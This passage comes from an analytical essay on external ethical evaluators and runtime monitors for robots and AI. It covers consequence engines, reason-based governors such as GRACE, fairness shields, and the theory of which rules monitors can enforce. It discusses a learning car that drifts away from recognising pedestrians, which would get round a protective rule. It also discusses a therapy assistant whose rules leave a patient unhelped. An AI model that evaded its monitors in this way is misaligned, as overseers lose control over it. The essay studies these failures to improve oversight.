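Here *d* is the final distance in metres. The score *q* is close to 0 at the dangerous place and close to 1 when *d* is more than about half a metre. If the person was safe and had given no order, the evaluator added the robot's score to the person's. Otherwise it used only the person's score. It overrode the controller when the scores of the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

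Four experiments tested the priorities among the laws; the plots for the first show five trials. The robot avoided a dangerous place when nobody had ordered it there, and walked to it when ordered to. It blocked a person's path to danger even when this brought the robot itself closer to the danger or delayed an order. The result on obedience is weaker than it sounds because the evaluator contained nothing that represented a duty to obey. Once there was an order, the evaluator left the robot's own safety out of the sum, so every option scored the same and it did not intervene.

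The researchers then ran the same software with two people walking towards two dangerous places. They expected a reasonable robot to first save whoever was closer to danger, but the robot saved the slower walker, who was further away.

The robot goes to the person with more time to spare because the formula gives that choice a higher total. Suppose the robot can stop the slower person a metre from danger or the faster one 30 cm from danger, and that the other person reaches the dangerous place and scores 0.08. Stopping the slower person gives a total of 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08, while stopping the faster one gives 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70. The robot also scores only one action at a time, so it cannot account for a plan that saves the faster person first and the slower one afterwards. In ten more runs the researchers set both walkers to the same speed, and the robot went for whichever happened to be slower.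 Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this behaviour and recommended formal verification to catch such cases.

### What verification changed and proved

By then Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had verified a version of the e-puck engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). The original program mixed ethical scoring with the robot's ordinary choice of actions, and its makers could check it only by running it. The new version was a separate component with explicit settings for the priority order of types of individual (here humans before robots) and the severity of each kind of outcome.

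The component first keeps only the actions with the lowest total severity of harm to humans. It then keeps those that are best for robots, and the robot takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal. As with Ethan's ranks, no benefit lower in the order can make up for harm to a human. Because the component adds up the severities for all humans, it also tends to minimise the number of people harmed.

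The researchers used model checking on a simplified version of the hole scenario. The world was a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a person never fell in if the robot believed that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them.

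The checker could not prove that nobody ever fell in. A second tool calculated that the first person never fell in, but that the second did with probability 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. By the time the second person needed help, the hole was in the way. The engine allowed the opening move because it simulated only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless action might leave only bad ones for later.

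Dennis and colleagues also checked the component without specifying a particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, making 65,536 cases. In all of them, if the component selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole, it predicted the same for every other action. As with Ethan, the proof is about what the program believes, so it holds even when the simulator's predictions are wrong.

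### A planner and a record of decisions

An evaluator that only screens the controller's proposals cannot start a rescue that the controller never proposed. The e-puck engine avoided this by considering a grid of points around the hole, but that would be impractical for a robot with many possible actions. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore added a planner that runs only when every proposal would let the person get too close to danger. It produces three possible interception points on the person's predicted path, which the evaluator also simulates.

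They also replaced the combined score with a series of comparisons. The evaluator first compares how close two tasks would let the person get to danger. If the tasks tie, it compares how well each carries out an order, and if they tie again, it compares the danger to the robot. Two tasks tie if both are good enough, for instance if both keep the person beyond a set distance from the danger. An ethical black box records the options, their measurements and the rule that decided between them.

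The researchers ran five experiments on NAO robots and reported one representative trial of each. The first four repeated the earlier tests of Asimov's laws. The fifth added a lower-priority rule that favoured interception points where the robot would wait longer, to allow for errors in its predictions. The robot then met the person on their path instead of arriving from the side, but much closer to the dangerous object. For this test the researchers had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous from 1 m to 0.5 m so that the rule would work in a small arena. The evaluator therefore still depended on numbers that somebody had to choose, even though a series of comparisons had replaced the weights.

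Verification also became harder as options were added. With two tasks to compare, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took less than a minute. With three, the researchers stopped the checker after a week. They then assumed that if one task is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. This reduced the model to about 1.7 million states, and each proof took between two and a half and just over three days. Bremner and colleagues gave informal arguments for the assumption.

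### GRACE and the ranking of reasons

A consequence engine needs a measure of how bad each outcome is. The alternative starts with *normative reasons*, which are facts that count for or against an action. For example, the fact that information is private is a reason not to disclose it. A reason still counts even when a stronger one outweighs it.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose an evaluator built on such reasons. GRACE, the Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of the agent's goal and has three parts:

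- The *moral module* derives which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk".
- The *decision module* contains the original agent. It chooses a concrete action that serves the agent's goal and should belong to one of those types.
- The *guard* checks whether the concrete action really does belong to a permitted type, and blocks it if not.

The moral module represents each reason as a default rule linking a kind of fact to a type of action, an approach that comes from the philosopher John Horty. A ranking settles conflicts between rules, but the ranking can be incomplete.

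Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It begins with two rules:

- δ1: if information is private, protect it.
- δ2: if the patient states a wish, follow it. This rule ranks above δ1.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so δ1 applies, and neither rule covers harm. The assistant can't tell the emergency services where the patient is, so it does nothing and the patient gets no help. All three parts have worked as designed, including the guard, which allows the assistant to do nothing because that discloses nothing.

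The correction comes from a *moral advisor*, which may be a person, a committee or some other authority outside the system. The advisor replies that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this as a new rule, δ3, and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, which here was only δ1.

If the patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene, all three rules apply. δ3 defeats δ1, so privacy no longer prevents a report. But the assistant cannot both follow the patient's wish under δ2 and report the risk under δ3, and neither rule has priority over the other, so the moral module permits either action. The decision module might estimate how likely the patient is to come to harm, or choose the action that best serves its therapeutic goal. If it decides to call for help, the guard checks that the number belongs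 to an emergency service.

So the part of the system that does no moral reasoning decides the hardest moral question in the example. The advisor can rank δ2 and δ3 afterwards, but that would be too late to help this patient.

Corrections can also apply too broadly, because they rank rules rather than individual cases. After the first correction, δ3 outranks δ1 whenever both apply. A patient who mentions a plan to get very drunk at a party might then have their location reported too, unless the advisor has supplied a further reason against reporting it or the module does not count that harm as foreseeable.

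The therapy assistant illustrates how the design should work but does not test it. Two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full version and plan to measure how reliable it is, how much it reduces performance and how well it learns from real human advisors.

### An agent that learns its reasons from a judge

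Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built and tested an agent on an earlier version of this design. In a simulated world, the agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge. It can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out. It starts with no moral reasons at all, and at each step it does the following:

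1. It receives the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water or on the bridge.
2. It applies the rules it has learned so far. One may oblige it to rescue people in the water, and another may forbid it to push anyone in.
3. It checks whether any single action complies with all these obligations. If none does, the higher-ranked rule wins. If the rules have no ranking, the agent picks one at random.
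4. It acts. If it has to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that purpose takes control. If it only has to avoid something, a filter removes the actions likely to cause it, and the agent takes the remaining action that best serves the delivery.
5. If a *moral judge* objects, the agent adds the judge's reason and ranks it above the reasons it has just acted on.

Suppose the agent is standing next to someone on the bridge while another person is drowning. The only step towards the drowning person would push the person on the bridge into the water. The agent has a rule to rescue people and a rule against pushing them, but no ranking between the two, and it randomly picks the rule against pushing. The filter removes the dangerous step, so the agent turns aside and continues its delivery. The judge objects that the agent should have attempted the rescue because someone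 was in the water. The rescue rule now ranks higher, so in the same situation the agent will push the person on the bridge into the water.

Dargasz calls this reasoning arguably sound. Many people would disagree, because it endangers one person to save another. A judge who disagreed would object when the agent pushed someone, and the agent would learn the opposite ranking. The method can produce either ranking and provides no way to determine which is right.

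The random choice is meant to prevent paralysis. Dargasz compares an agent without it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. The dithering e-puck had a similar problem. Random choice may not solve it, because the published algorithm chooses again at every step. An agent with two unranked duties could start a rescue and abandon it a moment later.

In the first experiments, the agent learned the reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations that followed from them. A program with fixed rules served as the judge, so the tests show that the agent can learn a consistent standard. Dargasz suggests giving this role to a group of stakeholders, who may be less consistent.

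### A learned estimate of risk for robot arms

Weighing reasons and simulating consequences both require someone to specify what matters, but a machine-learning model can learn this from examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use such a model to judge tasks for a robot arm. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules.

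The network is DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers trained it further on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − max p) + 0.2 × Var(p)

The second term is meant to raise the score when the network is unsure, and the third measures the difference between the network's two probabilities. If R is below a set threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

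The last two terms have little effect on the score, which mostly follows the estimated probability of harm. With only two categories, the probabilities are furthest apart when the network is most certain, so the third term rises as the second falls, and together they always add between 0.05 and 0.10. The paper also describes symbolic checks of obligations, but the only explicit rule in the published algorithm is the threshold.

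The main test used descriptions from ETHICS that the researchers had held back from training:

| | Classed as acceptable | Classed as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable actions | 419 | 866 |

The network was correct about 73% of the time but missed about a third of the unacceptable actions. Its error measure rose during training from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on the held-back descriptions, while falling close to zero on the training examples. This is a sign of *overfitting*, which means the network was memorising its examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting but say it fits the governor's purpose as a cautious safety filter. The table suggests that it doesn't, because a cautious filter should produce more false alarms than misses, and this one produced more misses.

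The researchers also gave the governor simulated descriptions of robot-arm tasks. They report that tasks with possible physical harm received high scores and triggered the safe position. They did not test the governor on a physical arm. Because the governor scores only the description, "put the tray on the table" gets the same score whether or not someone's hand is in the way. The researchers intend other safety systems to handle such hazards.

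### Harms that each method misses

A consequence engine handles collisions well because it can predict them in situations nobody has encountered before, as long as it has a reasonable model of how people and objects move.

Harm to privacy is harder to simulate than physical harm. Suppose the care robot is about to read a patient's glucose level aloud while a visitor is in the room. In a simulation of bodies and objects, speaking is as safe as staying silent. To register the harm, the simulator would have to represent what the visitor learns and whether the patient minds, and someone would have to decide how bad that is compared with a collision. Dennis and colleagues cite the conflict between privacy and reporting as a case their version is too simple to handle, because it treats an outcome as equally bad in every context.

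Patient autonomy raises a similar difficulty. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that their design could deal with a patient who refuses medicine by having the robot keep reminding the patient as long as the benefit of taking it, or the harm of not taking it, was above a threshold. But a health worker or a database would have to supply the prediction, so the simulator would contribute little. The patient's right to refuse would affect only how high the threshold was set. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* claims only that such robots attend to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered.

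A system like GRACE would handle the visitor easily, without predicting anything, if it had the rule that private information should be protected. If the rule were missing, the moral module would not prohibit the action and the guard would not block it. The therapy assistant failed in this way, and the fault was discovered only because an advisor noticed that a patient had needed help. Someone who reviews only blocked actions would not find such a gap.

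The learned governor might recognise the breach of privacy without a specific rule, since its training examples cover many kinds of wrongdoing. But a nurse who disagreed with its verdict would see only a number. In GRACE, the nurse could find the reason behind the verdict and ask the advisor to rank that reason differently.

Ranked reasons also reflect little of how large or how likely a harm is. The rule against disclosing private information has the same rank whether the visitor would learn a glucose reading or a psychiatric diagnosis, unless someone writes separate rules for the two. Dargasz lists expected outcomes as a possible basis for ranking reasons in future work. The ranking would then depend more on the details of the case, but the agent would again need predictions, and someone would have to decide how much each harm counts.

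## What an outside evaluator can enforce

An evaluator can reach the right verdict about the care robot and still be unable to make the robot act on it. Whether the evaluator can enforce a duty depends on its powers and on the duty's logical form. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they also attach monitors to programs they did not write, and they have proved which rules a monitor with given powers can enforce.

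### Safety and liveness

These researchers describe behaviour as a *run*, a sequence of actions and events that may stop or go on for ever. A *property* is a rule that each run, taken alone, either satisfies or breaks. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define two kinds:

- P is a *safety property* if every run that breaks P has a finite beginning such that every continuation of that beginning also breaks P.
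- P is a *liveness property* if every finite run has at least one continuation that satisfies P.

In symbols, σ and τ are runs, σ′ is a finite run, and σ′ ≼ σ means that σ begins with σ′:

Safety: for every σ, ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ such that ∀τ ≽ σ′, ¬P(τ)

Liveness: for every finite σ, ∃τ ≽ σ such that P(τ)

"Never share a patient's data without consent" is a safety property. If the robot reads a patient's results to a visitor without consent, it breaks the rule at a definite moment and cannot undo the breach later. "Tell the nurse", with no time limit, is a liveness property. The robot may still tell the nurse tomorrow, however long it has kept silent, so no finite record can prove a breach. The terms do not refer to physical safety, so the duty to tell the nurse about low glucose is a liveness property even though it protects a patient's health.

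Many duties combine safety and liveness properties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) cites a general result that every property of single runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the care robot shares data by default with a person who asks for it, but if the patient has not consented or the person has no authorisation, it must refuse and explain why. The ban on sharing in those cases is a safety property, while the duties to share and to explain are liveness properties. A robot that ignored every request would never break the ban, but it would fail both duties.

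### Monitors that can only halt a system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a system's steps and stops the system just before a violation. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor sees one run, so the rule must judge each run without reference to others.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If the run would become unacceptable at the next step, the monitor has to stop it there, even if a later step would have put things right, because that later step may never come.
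3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite time.

Any rule that fits all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider's example of a rule that does not fit is a seller's duty to provide a service once the customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can simply do nothing. Similarly, an evaluator could block everything the care robot does except messaging the nurse, but the robot could stand still.

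A veto is milder than a halt because the robot can still propose something else. According to Schneider, allowing another proposal does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

Even a ban needs a complete definition of the banned action. Schneider discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden. The care robot can disclose a glucose reading by saying it, showing it on its tablet, or explaining to a visitor why the patient cannot have cake. A veto that covers only the first two still allows the third.

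### Monitors that can add and withhold actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave the monitor two more powers. It can *suppress* an action, so that the system carries on as if the action had happened, and it can *insert* an action on the system's behalf. They required the monitor to be sound, meaning its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

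Suppose a robot may release medical data only if it also records the release in an audit log. If it releases the data first, it violates the rule until it makes the log entry. A monitor that can only halt the robot would have to block every release, including those the robot was about to log. A monitor that can also delay actions can hold the data back and let them through with the log entry, only if the robot makes one.

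With this technique, a monitor can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite run complies with such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite initial segments comply. These properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither. The proof also requires that the monitor can compute whether a finite run complies, and that a system that does nothing complies.

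The theory assumes that the monitor can suppress and insert any action, but Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails in practice. A monitor cannot suppress an email and report it as sent if the program needs the reply. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks. In the care robot's case, the evaluator may simply have no connection to the nurse's pager.

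If the duty to message the nurse has no deadline, it is also hard for the evaluator to know when to insert the message. Sending it immediately may duplicate a message the planner was about to send, but if the evaluator waits, there is never a point at which the planner has definitely failed. SLEEC@run.time avoids this problem by imposing the duty at once, but the rule on snacks doesn't limit how long the robot may take to carry it out.

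### What a deadline changes

"Tell the nurse within five minutes" is a safety property, since no later message can satisfy it once five minutes have passed in silence. A veto cannot enforce this duty because blocking an action does not stop time from passing. Schneider himself noted that some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting a system.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After three ticks without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The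 fourth tick, which the monitor cannot prevent, breaks the rule.

If the evaluator can act, it can give the planner most of the five minutes and then send the message itself, as long as it leaves enough time for the message to arrive. The deadline makes a breach provable and lets the evaluator work out when to step in. The system's rule writers therefore have a practical reason to put a time limit on every duty to act.

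### Treating like cases alike

Some moral requirements apply to a set of runs rather than to any single run. The care robot's meal rule allows a patient a different dish if they are "particularly distressed". Suppose the robot's software recognises distress less readily in patients with a strong accent. An evaluator would have to compare patients to find the unfairness, because the log of each lunch would correctly show the robot allowing a different dish to patients it had classified as distressed and refusing one to patients it had classified as calm.

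Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. One of their examples is a bound on response time. "The average response in each run takes less than a second" is a property of single runs, but "the average over all runs is less than a second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on the others. If each run is one patient's stay and T is the set of all the runs the robot can produce, treating like cases alike has a similar form:

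For all t, t′ in T: if the patients in t and t′ are alike, the robot treats them alike.

No single run can show whether a robot treats similar patients consistently. Suppose one patient gets the dish in run t, and a patient just like them does not in run t′. A robot that could produce only t would be consistent, as would one that could produce only t′, but a robot that can produce both is not. If consistency were a property of single runs, the robot that can produce both would also be consistent, because each run is acceptable on its own.

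An evaluator that watches many patients over a long period can do more, because it can compare cases within a single run. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Henzinger, 2025) describes monitors that raise an alarm whenever two similar past inputs to a model led to dissimilar outputs. Each new input requires a search through the earlier ones for similar cases, and much of the paper is about making that search fast. Such a monitor can detect unequal treatment only between patients it has observed, so if the ward has never had two similar patients with different accents, it cannot detect unequal treatment based on accent.

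*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) proposes that each new decision must be at least as favourable as earlier decisions about similar people, so treatment can become more generous over time but not less. An evaluator could enforce this by checking each decision as it arises against its records of earlier ones. However, one early mistake in a patient's favour would bind the robot in every similar case afterwards.

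### Fairness over many decisions

Most work on fairness at runtime concerns groups. A common measure is *demographic parity*, which compares the share of people in each group who receive a favourable decision. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison, but only among people who deserve a favourable decision.

Some evaluators only measure and report. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that estimate after every event how biased a system has been so far, with bounds on the error. The monitors need no access to the system's model, but they assume the system is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) covers systems that people retrain as the population changes, partly in reaction to earlier decisions. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues,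 2026) presents a tool for lending, hiring and criminal justice that lets users write fairness rules directly as conditional probabilities. The paper connects the tool with the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires.

Other evaluators intervene in the decisions themselves. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a program called a *shield* between a classifier and the people it assesses. For each person, the shield receives their group, the classifier's recommendation and the penalty for overruling it, and makes the final decision. The designers compute the shield's policy by working backwards from the last of a fixed number of decisions. They assign an infinite penalty to any final gap between the groups that exceeds the limit, and at each earlier point the shield picks the decision with the lower expected penalty. If the forecast of future applicants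 is inaccurate, the shield overrules the classifier more than necessary, but the final gap still stays within the limit.

The researchers tested this on standard data about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never exceeded it, but they were less accurate. With a permitted gap of 0.1, the average loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to about 9% for demographic parity, and from about 2% to 60% for equal opportunity.

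The guarantee covers a fixed number of decisions, and starting afresh for each period can fail. An example adapted from the paper shows how, with the figures giving favourable decisions out of all requests:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Second week | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 |
| Both weeks | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two groups have equal rates within each week, but over the two weeks together group A's rate is 90% and group B's is 10%. A shield that the researchers recomputed each period from the full history stayed within the limit in every test.

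*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) connects this work with safety (staying within a tolerated range at all times) and liveness (converging on a target in the long run). Suppose the target is 50% favourable decisions and the tolerated range is 40% to 60%. A simple shield intervenes only when the next decision would push the average out of the range, and then forces the opposite decision, so the average can stay near the edge indefinitely. An *energy shield* overrules decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from the target. If the classifier's own rate of favourable decisions is stable, a suitably tuned energy shield makes the average converge on the target, and breaches of the range become rare. If that rate keeps changing unpredictably, the shield can guarantee only a range for the average.

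Across 18 combinations of data and training method, the final gap between groups averaged 0.026 with the energy shield, compared with 0.036 and 0.072 for two earlier shields. The energy shield overruled about 25 of 500 decisions, while the shield with the 0.072 gap overruled about six.

These methods enforce equality between groups by changing decisions about individuals, but the shield has almost no information about those individuals. One applicant may lose a loan because of how the classifier treated the previous hundred applicants. With an energy shield, two identical applicants can get different decisions by chance. Enforcing fairness between groups can therefore violate the principle that similar cases should be treated alike.

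Rates also mean little when they are based on few decisions. Cano and colleagues point out that after four decisions the only possible rates are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, so no shield could meet a target of 60 to 70%. A rehabilitation ward with a dozen patients might need months of records before a gap between groups was meaningful.

### The ethics state space

De Sanctis and colleagues have their own account of enforcement, in terms of states rather than runs. They divide the morally relevant states of the robot and its surroundings into three regions:

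- In the *ethics-respectful* region, the robot's behaviour meets the ethical standard. The evaluator takes this to be so whenever no rule is triggered.
- In the *ethics-critical* region, the behaviour may be unacceptable, but some sequence of corrective actions leads back to the respectful region. The evaluator takes this to be so whenever at least one rule is triggered.
- In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back.

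A system is *ethics enforceable* if, after any change of state, fulfilling some set of duties returns it to the respectful region. Even a routine situation can be ethics-critical. When a patient is ready for lunch, a rule requires the robot to deliver it, and the situation is ethics-critical until the food arrives.

Acting late can repair an omission, such as an undelivered meal, but it can't undo a disclosure once a visitor has heard the patient's results. An enforceable system therefore has to prevent such breaches in advance, while it can deal with unmet duties as they arise.

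A different problem arises on a busy ward, where a robot might answer every request and yet always have another outstanding. It would never reach the respectful region, although it had neglected nobody. Similarly, Ligatti and colleagues show that a rule requiring a program to close every resource it opens is not a renewal property if the program can open a new one before closing the last, because every resource may eventually be closed without all of them ever being closed at once.

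The weakest part of the account is its assumption that the rules are complete. Suppose a drowsy patient's glucose falls between meals and the patient does not ask for food. The rule on snacks applies only to patients who ask, and the rule that covers hypoglycaemia without a request applies only at mealtime. Since no rule applies, the evaluator treats the state as respectful and does nothing. The robot's ordinary software might alert the staff, but a planner that works only from the meal schedule would not.

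De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete rules, a lack of rules, or a robot's failure to carry out its duties can lead to the disregarding region. The evaluator can in principle detect a neglected duty but not a missing rule, because it cannot distinguish a situation without a rule from one without a moral problem. The procedure for writing the rules can also leave gaps, since it ends when the participants raise no new concerns, which may happen long before new situations stop arising on the ward. Ethics enforceability is therefore best understood as a claim about the situations that the rules cover.

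### When every option on offer is wrong

Suppose a patient who likes privacy is ready to exercise in a room that is too warm. The planner's options are to start with the door closed, which risks overheating the patient, or with the door open, which ignores their wish for privacy. The robot's rules instead require it to ask the patient whether the door may stay open. If the patient says no, the robot must close the door and alert the nurse, and the session does not start.

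If every option is a violation, an evaluator like Ethan would pick the least serious one, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether all the options are poor. To detect this, the evaluator needs a minimum standard that an option must meet. It then needs a way to obtain more options, such as the extra planner that Bremner and colleagues added.

The option missing from a planner's proposals will often be to ask the person a question. Dennis and Fisher argue that when a person's freedom to choose is at stake, an evaluator may have to find out what the person wants before it can judge. In their example, a home-support robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and from then on lets them smoke. A planner designed only to complete tasks is unlikely to propose such a conversation.

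### When stopping does harm

If an evaluator rejects every option, the system needs a default action. Holding fire was the obvious default for Arkin's weapon. The theory of monitors also assumes that stopping is acceptable. Schneider's second condition implies that a run that is acceptable so far remains acceptable if it ends there, and Ligatti and colleagues require that doing nothing satisfy the rule.

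Halting a care robot could harm patients. In the scenario that De Sanctis and colleagues describe, each patient's smartwatch sends its data only to the robot. If an evaluator halted the robot to stop it from disclosing a patient's results, nobody would receive the glucose readings. An evaluator that could block only the disclosure would avoid this harm.

Even a single veto can be harmful. Suppose a patient is asleep at lunchtime and the evaluator stops the robot from waking them. The veto protects the patient's rest, but missing a meal may endanger a person with diabetes. If the patient is in REM sleep, the rules forbid the robot to wake them and require it to inform the nurse. The nurse has more options than the robot, but this fallback works only if the nurse is free to come.

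Inaction can still be the right choice. When a tired patient complains during exercise, the robot normally encourages them, but it does nothing if the patient has asked to exercise in silence. Somebody has considered that situation and decided that silence is best, whereas an evaluator that defaults to inaction after rejecting every other option has not assessed whether inaction is right.

### Requisite variety and the ethical regulator theorem

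W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), put the need for options in general form in the 1950s. His *law of requisite variety* says that a regulator can keep outcomes within limits only if its responses are varied enough to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance:

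number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The mealtime rule gives a different response in each of four situations: remind the patient, wake them gently, let them sleep and inform the nurse, or alert the nurse. If the planner always proposes a reminder and the evaluator can only allow or block it, the evaluator has two responses for four situations and cannot secure the right result in all of them, however good its judgement. The law says only that variety is necessary, not that it is sufficient. A robot with a hundred gestures has plenty of variety, but it still cannot do what the patient needs if it has no way to call the nurse.

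Mick Ashby's *ethical regulator theorem*, published in 2020, makes the stronger claim that nine requisites are both necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective and ethical. Six concern effectiveness: clearly prioritised goals, truth about the past and present, variety of actions, ability to predict their effects, intelligence to choose among them, and influence over the regulated system. The other three are ethics (clearly prioritised rules), integrity of all subsystems, and transparency.

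The list is a useful checklist. An evaluator with a faulty glucose reading lacks truth, and one that cannot reach the nurse lacks variety or influence. But the claim that the requirements are sufficient is hard to accept, because the ethics requirement concerns the form of the rules, not their content. A hospital could rank its patients by wealth, write the ranking into clear, public rules, and build a reliable robot to apply them. The robot could meet all nine requirements and still treat poor patients very badly. Requiring the rules to be morally correct would solve this problem, but the theorem would then assume most of what it was supposed to prove.

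The requisites are also matters of degree. No evaluator has the whole truth or predicts perfectly, and the theorem does not specify how much of each is enough. Its formula for effectiveness takes five factors with no common scale (purpose, truth, predictability, intelligence and influence) and multiplies them by variety minus ethics. The subtraction reflects the idea that ethical rules remove options and so put an ethical regulator at a disadvantage against an unscrupulous competitor. That idea fits prohibitions, such as the ban on sharing data, much better than it fits duties to act, because a robot that must be able to tell the nurse needs an action that other robots may not need.

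## What an outside evaluator needs to know

An evaluator that can reach the nurse, supply the snack or block a disclosure still has to know when to do so. It judges a description of the situation, which may be wrong or leave out the fact that matters.

### From sensor readings to moral facts

No sensor measures whether a patient is at risk or has consented, so software has to derive such facts from what the sensors do measure. For the hungry patient, the derivation might go like this:

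1. The smartwatch reports 64 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood.
2. The software links the reading to a patient and checks that it is recent.
3. It compares the reading with a threshold, say 70, and records that glucose is low.
4. The rule on snacks makes this fact morally relevant, because the patient has asked for food.

An error in any of the first three steps can lead to a wrong verdict even when the rule is sound. If two patients have swapped watches, the robot may refuse food to the one who needs it and give the other a snack.

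Missing data can cause the same mistake, as when a landmark is missing from the map that Arkin's governor uses. If the watch's battery is flat and the software treats glucose as low only when it has a low reading, the robot refuses the snack. A safer design would record the glucose level as unknown and give the robot a duty in that case, such as asking how the patient feels.

An external evaluator may use the same evidence as the planner. If they rely on the same watch, they share its errors, so their agreement is not further evidence that the reading is correct.

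A learning system's information about its surroundings can also become less accurate over time. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, imagine a driverless car that slows down whenever it recognises pedestrians waiting at a junction. Because slowing down delays the car, it might gradually "unlearn" how to recognise them. The rule protecting pedestrians would remain, but the car would no longer apply it to people standing at the kerb. An evaluator could catch this only if it had its own means of detecting pedestrians, which the car's learning could not alter.

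### Recognising that a moral question has arisen

Some designs call on the evaluator only in situations marked in advance as moral. Arkin's governor, for example, examined proposals to use lethal force. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged, meaning that whatever the agent does, including nothing, may harm someone. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can hurt a cat by starting to move while the cat is on it. If he is right, it is doubtful that anyone could mark all such situations in advance.

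His main example is a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. It must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller, which the robot knows would be harmless. The robot calls the supervisor repeatedly, but the wireless connection is down. It can break the rule or leave the person in pain.

The state of the wireless connection turns a normally routine call to the supervisor into a dilemma, though few designers would list the connection's state among the morally relevant facts. An evaluator who didn't know about it might assume that the supervisor was about to answer and see no problem in waiting.

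Scheutz supports his claim with examples, but the claim leaves open how often ordinary decisions become morally charged. Still, it makes an external evaluator hard to design. If the evaluator examines every decision, it needs access to almost everything the robot can detect. If a filter forwards only the decisions that look morally significant, the filter has to recognise moral questions, which may be the hardest part of the task. Scheutz concludes that designers should build moral reasoning deep into the robot itself, but he sets aside the question of what perception the robot would need to recognise morally charged situations.

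Collecting more facts can also do harm. Scheutz describes a military vehicle that is transporting wounded soldiers when it receives a call from others trapped behind enemy lines. To find out whether a rescue is feasible, it would have to detour through enemy territory and put its passengers at risk. An evaluator that asks for more evidence before giving a verdict is therefore making a decision that may need moral assessment.

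### The Glass Box

In *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues propose an evaluator that checks only the system's inputs and outputs. Because it needs no access to the system's internal workings, it can monitor a neural network and a set of hand-written rules in the same way.

The method has two stages. In the *interpretation stage*, people translate a value such as fairness into norms, and the norms into requirements on inputs and outputs. Each link between a norm and a value has the form "X counts as Y in context C". In the *observation stage*, a monitor checks whether the system meets the requirements. People can also use the links to work backwards from the requirements a system meets to the interpretation of fairness it satisfies.

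Aler Tubella and colleagues illustrate this with a system that decides on mortgages. Three of their norms are:

- *Affordability.* If the monthly payments are less than 30% of the customer's expected income, the bank grants the loan.
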